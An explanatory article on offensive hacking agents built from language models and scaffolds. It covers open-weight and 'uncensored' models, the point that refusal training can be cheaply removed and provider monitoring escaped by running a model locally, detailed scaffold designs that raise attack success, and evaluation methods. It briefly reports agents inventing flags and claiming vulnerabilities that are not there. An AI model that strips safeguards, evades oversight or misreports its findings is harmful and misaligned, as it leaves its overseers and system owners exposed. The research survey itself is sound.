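# Offensive cyber agents built on uncensored open-weight models

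## What is an offensive cyber agent, and what do "open-weight" and "uncensored" mean?

An offensive cyber agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to break into computer systems. A person gives it a target and a goal. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the break-in succeeds or the agent stops. Security teams use such agents to find weak points in their own systems, governments and AI companies use them to measure how dangerous a new model is, and criminals can use them too.

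Efforts to automate hacking predate today's language models. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and exploited software flaws on their own. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) dates the real change to 2020 and after, when language models began to learn tasks from a few examples, look up information and use tools.

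A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor what customers do with it and cut them off. If the company publishes the model for download, it can't monitor or cut off people who run their own copies, and anyone with a copy can also undo the training that makes the model decline harmful requests.

### How a break-in proceeds

People also break into systems legitimately. In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to attack its systems and explain how they got in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on the subject, sets standards for such tests on government systems and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines the test as one in which testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", and compares it to a health check at the doctor's.

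Tests and real attacks therefore pass through much the same stages. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), which summarises guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, puts them in an order that is still useful to learn. Suppose a hotel hires a tester. The tester first looks for targets, using public registration records to find which internet addresses the hotel owns and a scan to find which machines respond there and what services they run. Next, the tester looks for a weakness, such as a booking server running an old version of a program with a published flaw. The tester then exploits the weakness, which means using the flaw to make the server do something its owner never allowed. The booking server may hold nothing of value, so the tester tries to move from the rights of an ordinary user to those of an administrator, and from that server to the machines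 behind it, where the payroll is stored. A single weakness is often not enough. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses on one or more systems, according to *Penetration testing*, a page from Jisc, the body that runs the British universities' network.

Defenders also use a finer list, ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It now lists 15 tactics for company networks, from reconnaissance through initial access, privilege escalation and lateral movement (moving further through the network) to data theft and finally damage. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that the April version split "defense evasion" into two tactics, stealth and the impairment of defences.

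A penetration tester, unlike a criminal attacker, has permission and reports the findings to the system's owner. Radack describes rules of engagement that set the limits before a test starts. Senior management agrees even to covert tests, which the IT staff don't know about. The tester then reports the vulnerabilities and how to fix them, a duty included in the British government's skill definition, *Penetration testing*. But you can't tell from the technical work alone whether someone has permission or will report the findings. For example, a tester and an attacker could both type the same request to check a server for a known flaw.

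A developer who wants a model to help defenders cannot simply leave out the skills that attackers want. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes offensive hacking and defensive security as closely intertwined abilities, and leaves open whether filtering a model's training data could limit the first without limiting the second. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives an example of defensive use. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an agent that hunts for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled attackers who were trying to exploit one. The report adds that such tools may also help malicious users find ways into systems, and that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more.

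### Model, scaffold and agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It can write the command to scan the hotel's network but can't run it. The scaffold, which some people call a harness, is the program around the model that lets it run commands. Bengio and colleagues define scaffolding as additional software that helps a model with certain tasks, and give a calculator as an example. In a cyber agent, the scaffold typically provides a command line, a place to keep notes, a way to plan and the chance to try again.

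An agent is a model and scaffold acting together in a loop to pursue a goal, with little or no human oversight. Xu and colleagues complain that most security research still concentrates on the model, which is only the core of an agent. A score on a hacking test measures one pairing of model and scaffold, so the same model may well score differently in another scaffold.

### Open-weight and closed models

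A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this term is usually wrong because the developer has released neither the training data nor the training software. The difference matters little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

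A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service. The line between "open" and "closed" is less sharp than the words suggest. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access and count four as closed, including one that lets customers train the model further through the developer's service but not download it.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release, because no one can recall the copies people have downloaded. Hosting sites can delete the model, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can share it again.

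People who are allowed to download a model may still lack the machines to run it. Tse and colleagues think that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining them takes a great deal of computing power and expertise. They also warn that one professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users would not need the team's expertise, but each would still need enough computing power to run the model.

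### Which safeguards survive the download

A developer that hosts its model controls every user's access to it, and most safeguards depend on that control. The developer can monitor use for signs of an attack and block dangerous requests and answers with classifiers, which are separate programs that read both. It can also check who its customers are, ban those who break the rules, and repair or withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which the company replaced with an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

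In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, states that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access, so no developer can apply them to everyone once the weights are public. A developer can release a classifier with the weights, which protects people from harmful output they don't want, but a user who wants that output can leave the classifier off.

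Some developers offer a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before widening access, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations. This approach gives developers time to look for safety problems before the weights are released, but no control over the copies people download afterward.

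Trained refusals are in the weights, so every downloaded copy has them at first. They come from safety fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model further after its main training to make it safer, partly on examples of declining harmful requests. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release, but AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

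"Only" is slightly too strong, because Tse and colleagues also recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data. They reason that a user cannot reactivate what a model never learned. Filtering is probably a weak defence against hacking. Harmful knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge, and a filtered model can still use information from a search tool, which a scaffold can provide.

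### What "uncensored" means

An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reports that one public hosting site has thousands of these variants, and that the alteration is cheap and takes little expertise. The term "uncensored" doesn't indicate how capable a model is, and an uncensored version of a weak model is still weak.

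People often use "uncensored" for two other things. One is a model that never refused, either because it had no safety fine-tuning or because its developer trained it to refuse little of this kind of work. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but it complied after a few more attempts.

The other is a model that someone has trained further on security work to change what it can do. A company that defends networks might have good reasons to do this and want to keep the model's refusals, while a criminal might want them gone. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models tuned to disable safeguards, and separately mention variants tuned to carry out malicious tasks. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on quite harmless data wore away a model's refusals,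 so a security firm could end up with an uncensored model by accident.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest way to examine a model is a chat test, in which an evaluator asks the bare model a question and grades its written answer. A harmless question might be why a website should never store its users' passwords as plain text. A good answer explains that a thief who copied the list could log in as any user. The model has no tools and gets no feedback that would let it notice a mistake.

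In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent has to find a string of characters, the flag, which the organisers have hidden where only a successful solver can reach it. In a beginner's puzzle, the flag might be in a photograph's file, in the part where cameras record the date and place. The solver has to think of looking there, extract the string and submit it. Harder puzzles require the solver to exploit a deliberately flawed program. Grading consists of comparing the submitted string with the flag, so a fluent but wrong explanation earns nothing.

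AISI's narrow cyber tasks likewise measure particular skills. Its comparison used 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must complete an attack made up of many linked steps. A toy version might have three machines: a reception computer where the agent starts, a print server where somebody has left a password, and a file server with a dummy document that the password unlocks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

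Small error rates compound over a long chain of steps. If an agent had a 95 percent chance of getting each of 32 steps right and could not retry, it would finish the whole chain with probability 0.95³², or about 19 percent. At 99 percent per step, the probability would be about 72 percent. Real steps are not independent and real agents do retry, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why a model can do well on separate puzzles and still stall in a cyber range.

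Ranges are still easier to attack than real networks. AISI's start with the attacker already inside the network, and they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges that other researchers can reuse, adds some of the missing difficulty. In its June 2026 tests, agents could detect and exploit weaknesses and extend their access. However, they overlooked hidden ways in, their performance varied from run to run, and they entered honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to catch intruders.

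### Two questions

The most capable models in AISI's tests have always been closed, and it is unclear how far a scaffold can narrow the gap between open-weight models and the best closed agents. When an open-weight model stalled partway through a cyber range, AISI could not tell from the record whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep track of a long plan. A better scaffold might supply memory and planning, but it can probably do much less about missing skill. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and says its results probably understate their capabilities slightly.

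A chat test can underestimate both a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests and its ability to carry them out as an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. A model that writes a faulty command fails a chat test, but in an agent it would receive the error message and could correct the command. A developer that relied on chat tests alone might therefore publish a model's weights believing they were harmless, and could not take them back after learning otherwise.

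## How does a scaffold turn a model that writes text into a system that acts?

The core of a scaffold is a loop that runs the model's commands and returns their output to the model. The other parts serve to keep that loop from going wrong.

### The loop

The scaffold starts each round by building a prompt from the goal, the latest output and its record of earlier rounds. The model responds with an action, usually a command. The scaffold runs the action, captures the output and checks whether the agent has reached its goal. If not, it adds the action and output to its record and starts another round. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or hits a limit on rounds, time or money.

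Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, write this as an algorithm with one loop inside another. In simplified form:

```
solved = false
attempt = 0
while not solved and attempt < k:
    memory = empty
    state = starting state of the target
    round = 0
    while not solved and round < N:
        action = model(goal, state, memory)
        state = execute(action)
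        solved = check(state)
        memory = memory + (action, state)
        round = round + 1
    attempt = attempt + 1
```

The inner loop is a single attempt of at most N rounds. Wei and colleagues set this limit to 20 by default and removed the tool that let their agent give up. The outer loop allows up to k attempts and clears the memory before each one, so a new attempt starts without the mistakes or discoveries of the previous one. The check returns only yes or no. In a CTF task, it compares a string with the flag. Wei and colleagues point out that real attacks often have an equally clear signal, since intruders can see whether they have obtained the protected data.

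Restarting requires a target that can return to its starting state. An attacker with a copy of a program can restart the attack as often as they like. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords doesn't allow this, so the algorithm sets k to 1 for such targets. Raising N also has limits, because agents sometimes get stuck repeating the same command.

### An early closed loop

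*Getting pwn'd by AI* (Happe and Cito, 2023) describes a script that was little more than the inner loop. It connected GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine, where the agent started as an ordinary user and had to become administrator. In each round, the script prompted the model for one command, ran it and put the output into the next prompt. It also prompted the model to look for weaknesses in that output. The script routinely gained administrator rights without a plan or specialised tools.

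It also had most of the problems that later scaffolds try to fix. GPT-3.5 could take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the script kept old output until that space was full. Runs differed, apparently because the model focused on one aspect of the machine at a time. The model sometimes tried to run a script that did not exist. It also searched for exploitable programs but didn't use the list it got back, which Happe and Cito took as a sign that either their script or the model could not plan several steps ahead.

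### Memory and the task tree

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted the ways existing models failed at hacking before designing their own system. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard to break into 13 practice machines, and a human expert typed in exactly what each model proposed, including obvious errors. Across 195 trials, the most common causes of failure were lost context (74 times) and false commands (55 times). Some trials had more than one cause.

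Context is the text a model can read when it writes its next answer, and its size is fixed. When a session outgrows it, some of the text is lost. If the lost text contains a password from the first hour, the agent can't use that password in the third hour. The models also tended to pursue their most recent finding, going deeper into one service and neglecting others they had found earlier.

PentestGPT, the system developed in this study, divides the work among three modules, each with its own conversation. The reasoning module keeps a task tree, a nested list of the steps tried, the findings and the remaining tasks. The generation module turns one task from the tree into exact commands. The parsing module shortens long tool output before it reaches the reasoning module.

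The tree is ordinary text, so the model can read and edit it. After each edit, the system checks that only the lowest-level tasks have changed, because a single command should not alter the overall plan. If anything else has changed, the model has to redo the edit. The reasoning module then picks the tasks that are ready, estimates which is most likely to succeed and recommends it.

PentestGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both closed models, and a person carried out the commands, so it was more of an adviser than an agent. The tree only partly solved the memory problem. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) reports that in long sessions the system still lost context, favoured recent information and invented commands.

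Later designs store the agent's findings outside the conversation. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PentestGPT V2, which keeps a database of hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities. Each entry includes when and where the agent found the information. At each step, the scaffold puts only the relevant entries into the prompt.

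Selecting entries helps even when the context is not full. In a controlled test by the same team, accuracy fell from 94 percent to 78 percent when the context was 60 percent full, and to 61 percent when it was 80 percent full. PentestGPT V2 therefore starts compressing old material when the context is 40 percent full. *Big Enough to Break Out* describes another approach, in which the model reads each source once, writes what it learns into a set of linked pages, and consults those pages afterwards.

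In *SoK*, a review of security agents, Khurana and Jain (2025) grade memory on a five-step scale. The lowest step is no memory beyond the current context, the next is a scratchpad that lasts for one session, and the fourth requires a record of where each fact came from. Happe and Cito's script would be at the lowest step and PentestGPT V2 near the fourth.

### Tools and retrieval

An agent can have the right idea and still fail because it gets a command's syntax wrong. Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs by five earlier systems and attributed 42 percent of the failures to missing tools, bad syntax, misread output or gaps in knowledge, and the other 58 percent to poor planning and lost information. Better tools fixed 68 percent of failures on tasks of one to three steps, but 79 percent remained on attacks that needed five to ten steps across several machines. The exact shares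 should be treated with some caution because two researchers sorted the runs by hand and the same team then built the remedy. But the pattern is plausible, since a longer attack gives an agent more chances to plan badly or lose information.

PentestGPT V2 deals with the first group through typed interfaces to 38 security tools. A typed interface specifies which values a tool needs, what kind of value each one is and what must be true before the tool can run. If the model leaves out a value or puts a word where a number belongs, the scaffold rejects the call without running the tool and returns the reason. It also converts the tool's output into a fixed format, which makes misreading less likely. For common jobs, it can try a second tool when the first one fails.

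Some tools, such as the debuggers programmers use to pause and inspect a program, stay open and wait for the next instruction. They don't fit a loop in which every command runs, prints its result and ends. EnIGMA, an agent for CTF tasks (Abramovich and colleagues, 2025), added interactive tools of this kind so that the model could keep a session open across several rounds.

Retrieval gives the model information it lacks. When PentestGPT V2 encounters an unfamiliar service, it searches a library of manuals, known vulnerabilities and general attack methods, and adds the relevant passage to the prompt. The library excluded published solutions to the practice machines, so the agent could not look up the answers.

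### Incalmo and attacks on whole networks

On a network of many machines, these problems make one another worse. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) tested existing scaffolds on simulated company networks. In the best of these scaffolds, between 47 and 90 percent of the commands were irrelevant to a successful attack. One run of 108 commands built up a context of 54,000 tokens, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

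In Incalmo, the model chooses among five tasks instead of issuing commands: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching for information and copying data out. It writes its choices as short Python functions, and conventional programs that contain no language model carry out the tasks. Three services support the model and these programs. One records what the agent has learned about the network, another works out possible routes through it, and the third maintains control of machines the agent has already taken over.

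The model therefore decides where to go next and leaves the technical work to expert-written programs. Without the five tasks, the system succeeded in none of ten test networks. Incalmo handles only known vulnerabilities for which its programs have a method, so a success shows more about a model's planning than its skill at hacking. Such a test could help answer AISI's open question about why models stall in cyber ranges.

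Singer and colleagues report results for ten closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also tried open-weight models but got no meaningful results.

### Planning as a search

Good tools don't help an agent that is following a hopeless path. Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that most planning failures happen because agents can't judge during a run how hard a path will be. An agent may keep trying in one place until its budget runs out, whereas a human tester will usually look elsewhere after five failures.

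PentestGPT V2 keeps a tree of possible attacks, as its predecessor did, but ordinary code maintains the tree, so the model cannot garble it. The scaffold gives each branch a difficulty score between 0 and 1:

difficulty = 0.3·H + 0.3·(1 − E) + 0.2·C + 0.2·(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps left, scaled so that the shortest open branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for a password that works, averaged along the branch. C is the share of the context already in use, and S is the success rate on the branch so far. H is scaled because the model is better at ranking branches by length than at estimating the number of steps left. In a pilot study, GPT-4o's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but it ranked the branches fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 with the true ranking.

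The agent gathers more information before attacking if the score is above 0.6, and attacks if it is below 0.3. Between those values, the model chooses. The scaffold drops a branch whose score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but can reopen it if the agent later finds a credential that might help.

To choose which branch to work on, the scaffold uses a formula from a family of search methods best known from programs that play board games:

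priority = promise + √2 · √(ln T / t) − 0.5 · difficulty

Promise is the estimated chance that the branch leads to a break-in, T is the number of actions so far, and t is the number spent on this branch. The middle term grows while the agent neglects a branch, so the agent eventually returns to it. On the 13 practice machines, PentestGPT V2 went about five steps down a path before changing course, compared with about twelve for the original PentestGPT.

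PentestGPT V2's method has trouble distinguishing a hard path from an unfamiliar one. One practice machine used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the right service, failed three times and dropped the branch, as its rules required. Decoys can also mislead it because a convincing fake service looks like good evidence. PentestGPT V2 is a single agent, and the team's main tests used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are all closed models.

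### Checking claims and dividing the work

Language models sometimes report a vulnerability that isn't there. A CTF task exposes a false report immediately because the agent can't produce the flag. Real applications have no flags, so the scaffold needs another way to check the agent's reports.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes a system called MAPTA that includes that check. One of its agents, the validator, tests each claimed vulnerability by running a small demonstration on a test copy, then returns a pass or a fail with the evidence. The validator can still mistake an unusual feature for a flaw, or miss a real flaw that appears only under conditions the test copy lacks.

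MAPTA also has a coordinator that plans and one or more sandbox agents that do the detailed work. Each sandbox agent has its own context, which keeps pages of tool output out of the coordinator's context. They all share one virtual machine, so when one agent obtains a file or login session, the others can use it.

The system also tracks its spending and can stop a job that passes a limit. This is sensible because failures cost more than successes. On 104 web-security tasks from the company XBOW, the median cost was 7 cents for a solved task and 36 cents for an unsolved one. David and Gervais (2025) suggest stopping after about 40 tool calls, 30 cents or five minutes without significant progress.

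MAPTA ran only on GPT-5, a closed model. Its coordinator solved 76.9 percent of the XBOW tasks working alone, with the flag serving as the check. The full team of agents worked only on ten real open-source applications, where it could also read the source code.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on how the team is organized. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026), three agents working separately confirmed the vulnerability in 64 percent of runs, a single agent in 51 percent, and a team under a central planner in 37 percent. The planner listed several possible vulnerabilities, but the team acted only on the first. The three separate agents exchanged nothing and the system kept the best result, so their advantage seems to come more from having three attempts than from teamwork.

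### What a plain coding agent already has

A plain coding agent, meaning a general command-line programming assistant, has rough equivalents of much of this machinery. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) point out in *Baselines Before Architecture* that attacking a website is largely a programming task. The agent writes a script that sends requests, runs it, reads the response and revises the script. It can keep a password in a variable and chain steps as function calls.

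Such an agent has the loop, which its makers have already put a great deal of work into making reliable, but no security-specific planner, attack tree or library of attack methods. Anyone who can install a programming assistant can therefore get a usable scaffold, so the specialised parts should be judged by how much they improve on that baseline.

### One invented run

Suppose an agent attacks a practice copy of a public library's catalogue website. The flag is in a file that only the librarian's account can read. The agent has three attempts of 20 rounds each, and its scaffold combines parts from the systems above.

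In round 1 the agent scans the site. The parser cuts the thousands of lines of output down to two facts: the site has a staff login page, and its catalogue software is an old version. The scaffold opens a branch for each.

Guessing the librarian's password looks like the shortest route, so H is 0. The evidence is moderate (E = 0.5), the context is nearly empty (C = 0.05), and the success rate starts at 0.5 because the agent hasn't made any attempts yet. The difficulty is 0 + 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.26, which is low enough for the agent to attack this branch. In rounds 2 to 4, the agent tries three passwords, and all are wrong. The branch now looks like the longest one (H = 1), E has fallen to 0.3, C has risen to 0.15, and the success rate has fallen to 0.2. The difficulty is now 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.70, so the agent leaves the login page and turns to the software.

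In round 5 the model calls a tool but leaves out a required value. The typed interface rejects the call and names the missing value, which the model supplies in round 6. Retrieval then finds a manual page with a note that this version leaves backup files in a public folder. The folder holds 400 of them, so the coordinator has a second agent with its own context read them. That agent returns one line with the librarian's current password, and the scaffold stores it in the database.

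By round 12 the context is 40 percent full and the scaffold compresses the older output, but the password is kept because it is in the database. In round 13 the model submits a made-up string as the flag, and the check rejects it. Meanwhile, the stored password has made the login branch promising again. The agent logs in, opens the file and, in round 15, submits the right string, which ends the loop.

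If the agent had still been searching after round 20, the outer loop would have restored the website and started a second attempt with an empty memory. The agent would have had to find the password again.

### What changes when the model is open

The loop is the same for an open-weight model, but the user can run the model on a machine they control. Happe and Cito noted in 2023 that switching to a local model would remove every check that runs on the provider's server. It would also keep the tester's data private and avoid per-request fees, although the user would have to supply the hardware.

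Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's GPT-5 or its "o" series of reasoning models because a safeguard in the company's service blocked the attacks. The protection was uneven, since David and Gervais ran all of MAPTA's tests on GPT-5. Singer and colleagues also told the leading model companies about their findings so that the companies could watch for such attacks and add safeguards. When a model runs on the user's own machine, its developer cannot monitor traffic or ban an account. A scaffold tuned to that copy will also keep working, because the copy changes only if the user changes it.

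Wei and colleagues represent an agent as a model, a memory and a scaffold. Someone who rents a closed model can freely change the memory and scaffold, but can change the model only as far as its developer allows. An open-weight model removes that limit, so the user can also improve the agent by training the model further on the agent's own successful runs.

The main technical drawback of open-weight models has been that they are worse at writing commands, especially the small models. A scaffold can act on a model's answer only if it can find the command or tool call in it, and a missing bracket or misnamed field may leave it with nothing to run. When Singer and colleagues tried DeepSeek and Llama 3 in their tests of earlier scaffolds, the models did not follow instructions and could not execute commands correctly. The researchers give no figures, and both model families have newer versions.

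More recent evidence suggests that the problem depends more on a model's size and age than on whether its weights are public. Wei and colleagues ran their loop on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a mid-sized open-weight model from China's Alibaba. In their comparison of agent teams, David and Gervais (2026) used Kimi K2, a much larger open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, alongside two closed models. Kimi K2 used the same tools and confirmed 52 percent of the vulnerabilities, compared with 50 percent for GPT-5.2.

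A scaffold can make up for some of this weakness by rejecting a malformed call and prompting the model again. Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that many older components worked around the limits of 2023 models, such as short contexts and poor knowledge of tools, and that these components become less useful as models improve. A small open-weight model running on modest hardware probably still has several of those limits, so its user may benefit more from the older components than the user of a leading closed model would.

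## Why can a chat test understate what such a system can do?

A chat test grades a model's first answer, but an agent doesn't have to get its first answer right. Models may also refuse more often in one setting than in the other, but this paragraph assumes that the model does its best in both.

Suppose a model is given the harmless task of recovering a sentence from a scrambled file. It correctly works out the scrambling method and writes a short program to reverse it, but the program needs a library that the computer doesn't have. That answer fails in a chat test, but in an agent, the scaffold runs the program and returns an error that names the missing library. The model, with the same knowledge it had in the chat test, then installs the library, runs the program again and gets the sentence.

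Feedback also supplies facts missing from the question. An attack often depends on details such as a program's version or the layout of its memory. An agent can look these up on the machine, while a model answering from a written description has to guess.

Hacking suits this kind of correction because success is usually obvious and, where the target can be reset, a failed attempt has few consequences. Wei and colleagues add that one successful attack can earn enough to pay for many failed ones.

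### The arithmetic of a retry

The 32-step chain described earlier, with a 95 percent chance of success at each step, succeeds about 19 percent of the time without retries. Now allow one retry per step. A step fails only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so it succeeds with probability 0.9975. The chance of completing the chain becomes 0.9975³², or about 92 percent. In general, if p is the chance of success on one try, r the number of tries allowed at each step and n the number of steps:

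chance of completing the chain = (1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

The effect is larger for a weaker model. If each try at a step has an 80 percent chance of success, an agent with one try per step would complete the chain less than once in a thousand attempts, and an evaluator might reasonably call the model harmless. With two tries per step it would succeed 27 percent of the time, and with three tries 77 percent.

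Retrying a failed step also takes far fewer commands than restarting the whole chain. When each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, five complete attempts at the chain without retries give about a 66 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Allowing one retry per step gives a single attempt a 92 percent chance and adds fewer than two commands on average, because only one step in twenty fails the first time.

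The formula treats the second try as independent of the first, but in real runs a model that failed because it doesn't know something will probably fail again. Suppose half of the failures are slips and half come from missing knowledge. Then, even with unlimited retries, each step can succeed at most 97.5 percent of the time, and the full chain of 32 steps at most 0.975³², or about 44 percent. Some agents also don't vary their attempts. *Watching Agents Work*, a 2026 audit of hacking agents by Koyalwar, describes a run in which the agent read the right address in a configuration file and then sent requests to the wrong one 24 times in a row.

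Some steps, such as a login that locks after a mistake, allow only one try. If four of the 32 steps are like this, the chance of completing the chain falls from 92 to about 76 percent. On a defended network, one mistake could end the attack.

The agent also has to notice when a step has failed. It gets a clear signal when it submits a flag, but a scan that missed a service looks just like a scan of a machine without that service. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, a June 2026 paper on web penetration testing, describes how such early mistakes lead to later ones. The evaluator may then record a failure to exploit a weakness that the agent never reached, so a test of a whole attack, like a chat test, can understate ability.

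The formula can also be too pessimistic. An error message may make a second try more likely to succeed than the first, and most scaffolds allow more than one retry. The 92 percent is therefore only an illustration, but it shows how much recovery from mistakes can matter. Under the formula, the 80 percent model with three tries per step completes the chain four times as often as the 95 percent model with one try.

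### What multiple-choice and single-answer tests measure

Some common tests of hacking ability don't involve any hacking. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions, written by experts, on biological, chemical and cyber threats. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts asked about closely related facts instead. A right answer in the cyber part, WMDP-cyber, therefore shows that a model can recognise a relevant fact in a short list.

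The first version of Meta's CyberSecEval, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), measured how often models suggested insecure code and how often they complied with requests to help with an attack. Another model judged compliance. A model could therefore score as dangerous for agreeing to help, even if its help was useless.

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) added tests of exploitation in *CyberSecEval 2*. They criticised multiple-choice tests for measuring how well models retrieve information instead of what the models can do. Their tests used programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted flaw that the model had to trigger by supplying an input. They generated most of the programs at random so that a model could not have memorised the solutions. Most models failed to solve the tests completely, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models needed more work before they could produce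 exploits on their own.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, objected that these tests gave the model a whole source file and required it to reply with only the finished input. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or inspect its memory. Human researchers make a guess, test it and revise it, and Glazunov and Brand warned that evaluators could miss a breakthrough if they didn't let models do the same. Wei and colleagues also fault CyberSecEval's exploitation tests for lacking interaction. They think multiple-choice tests offer limited insight too, because scores vary with the format of the prompt and the questions don't resemble real attacks.

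Developers of open-weight models use these tests when deciding what to release. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested a model before publishing its weights and compared it with three existing open-weight models. The tests were WMDP-cyber, Cybench (40 CTF tasks from professional-level competitions) and ten practice machines. The agents had only a command line and Python, and they got ten attempts at each task.

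| Model | WMDP-cyber | Cybench tasks solved | Steps completed on practice machines (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |

Llama 4 Maverick did best on the questions and worst on Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b did the opposite. This is weak evidence of a real reversal because only four tasks separate the models on Cybench, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of acting, which may have lowered its score.

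The models rank in nearly the same order on the practice machines as on the multiple-choice test. On the machines, Meta listed the intermediate steps for the agent and, when it failed one, gave it the correct result so that it could go on to the next. That made each step more like a separate question, which may explain the similar order. None of the models took over any of the ten machines.

Researchers disagree about how well cheaper tests can replace tests of agents. *APTBench* (2025) found that common benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding predict agent performance poorly, and suggests that many leading models now score similarly on them. *PACE* (2026) argues that a carefully chosen set of ordinary questions might still work, because software agents rely on skills, such as planning and writing code, that cheaper tests already measure. Both could be right, but someone would presumably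 have to run the agent tests first to learn which questions predict the results.

### The same model with and without tools

Glazunov and Brand compared the two kinds of test directly. Their results are dated, because they used models from 2023 and 2024, but few comparisons are as clean. They ran two groups of tests from CyberSecEval 2 both in the original format and in Naptime, a scaffold with a code browser, Python, a debugger and an automatic check of the answer. An attempt in Naptime could last up to 16 steps.

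The first group involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, scored 0.02 out of 1 with one reply and 0.20 with twenty. In Naptime it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. Most of the gain therefore came from the tools, the feedback and the room to reason, and only a small part came from extra guesses.

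The score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, rose only from 0.01 to 0.04. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models struggled to make several tool calls in a row without a mistake. The instructions also lowered scores because they didn't mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. When the researchers added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

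The second group covered more complicated memory errors. The best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76 in Naptime, but that increase overstates what the agent added. A better crash detector alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-reply score, and some of the programs had an easy solution that the designers had not intended. With the detector in place and the easy solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 in one reply and 0.32 in one attempt with tools. Over twenty tries, it scored 0.32 without tools and 0.55 with them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly worse with tools than without them on a single try.

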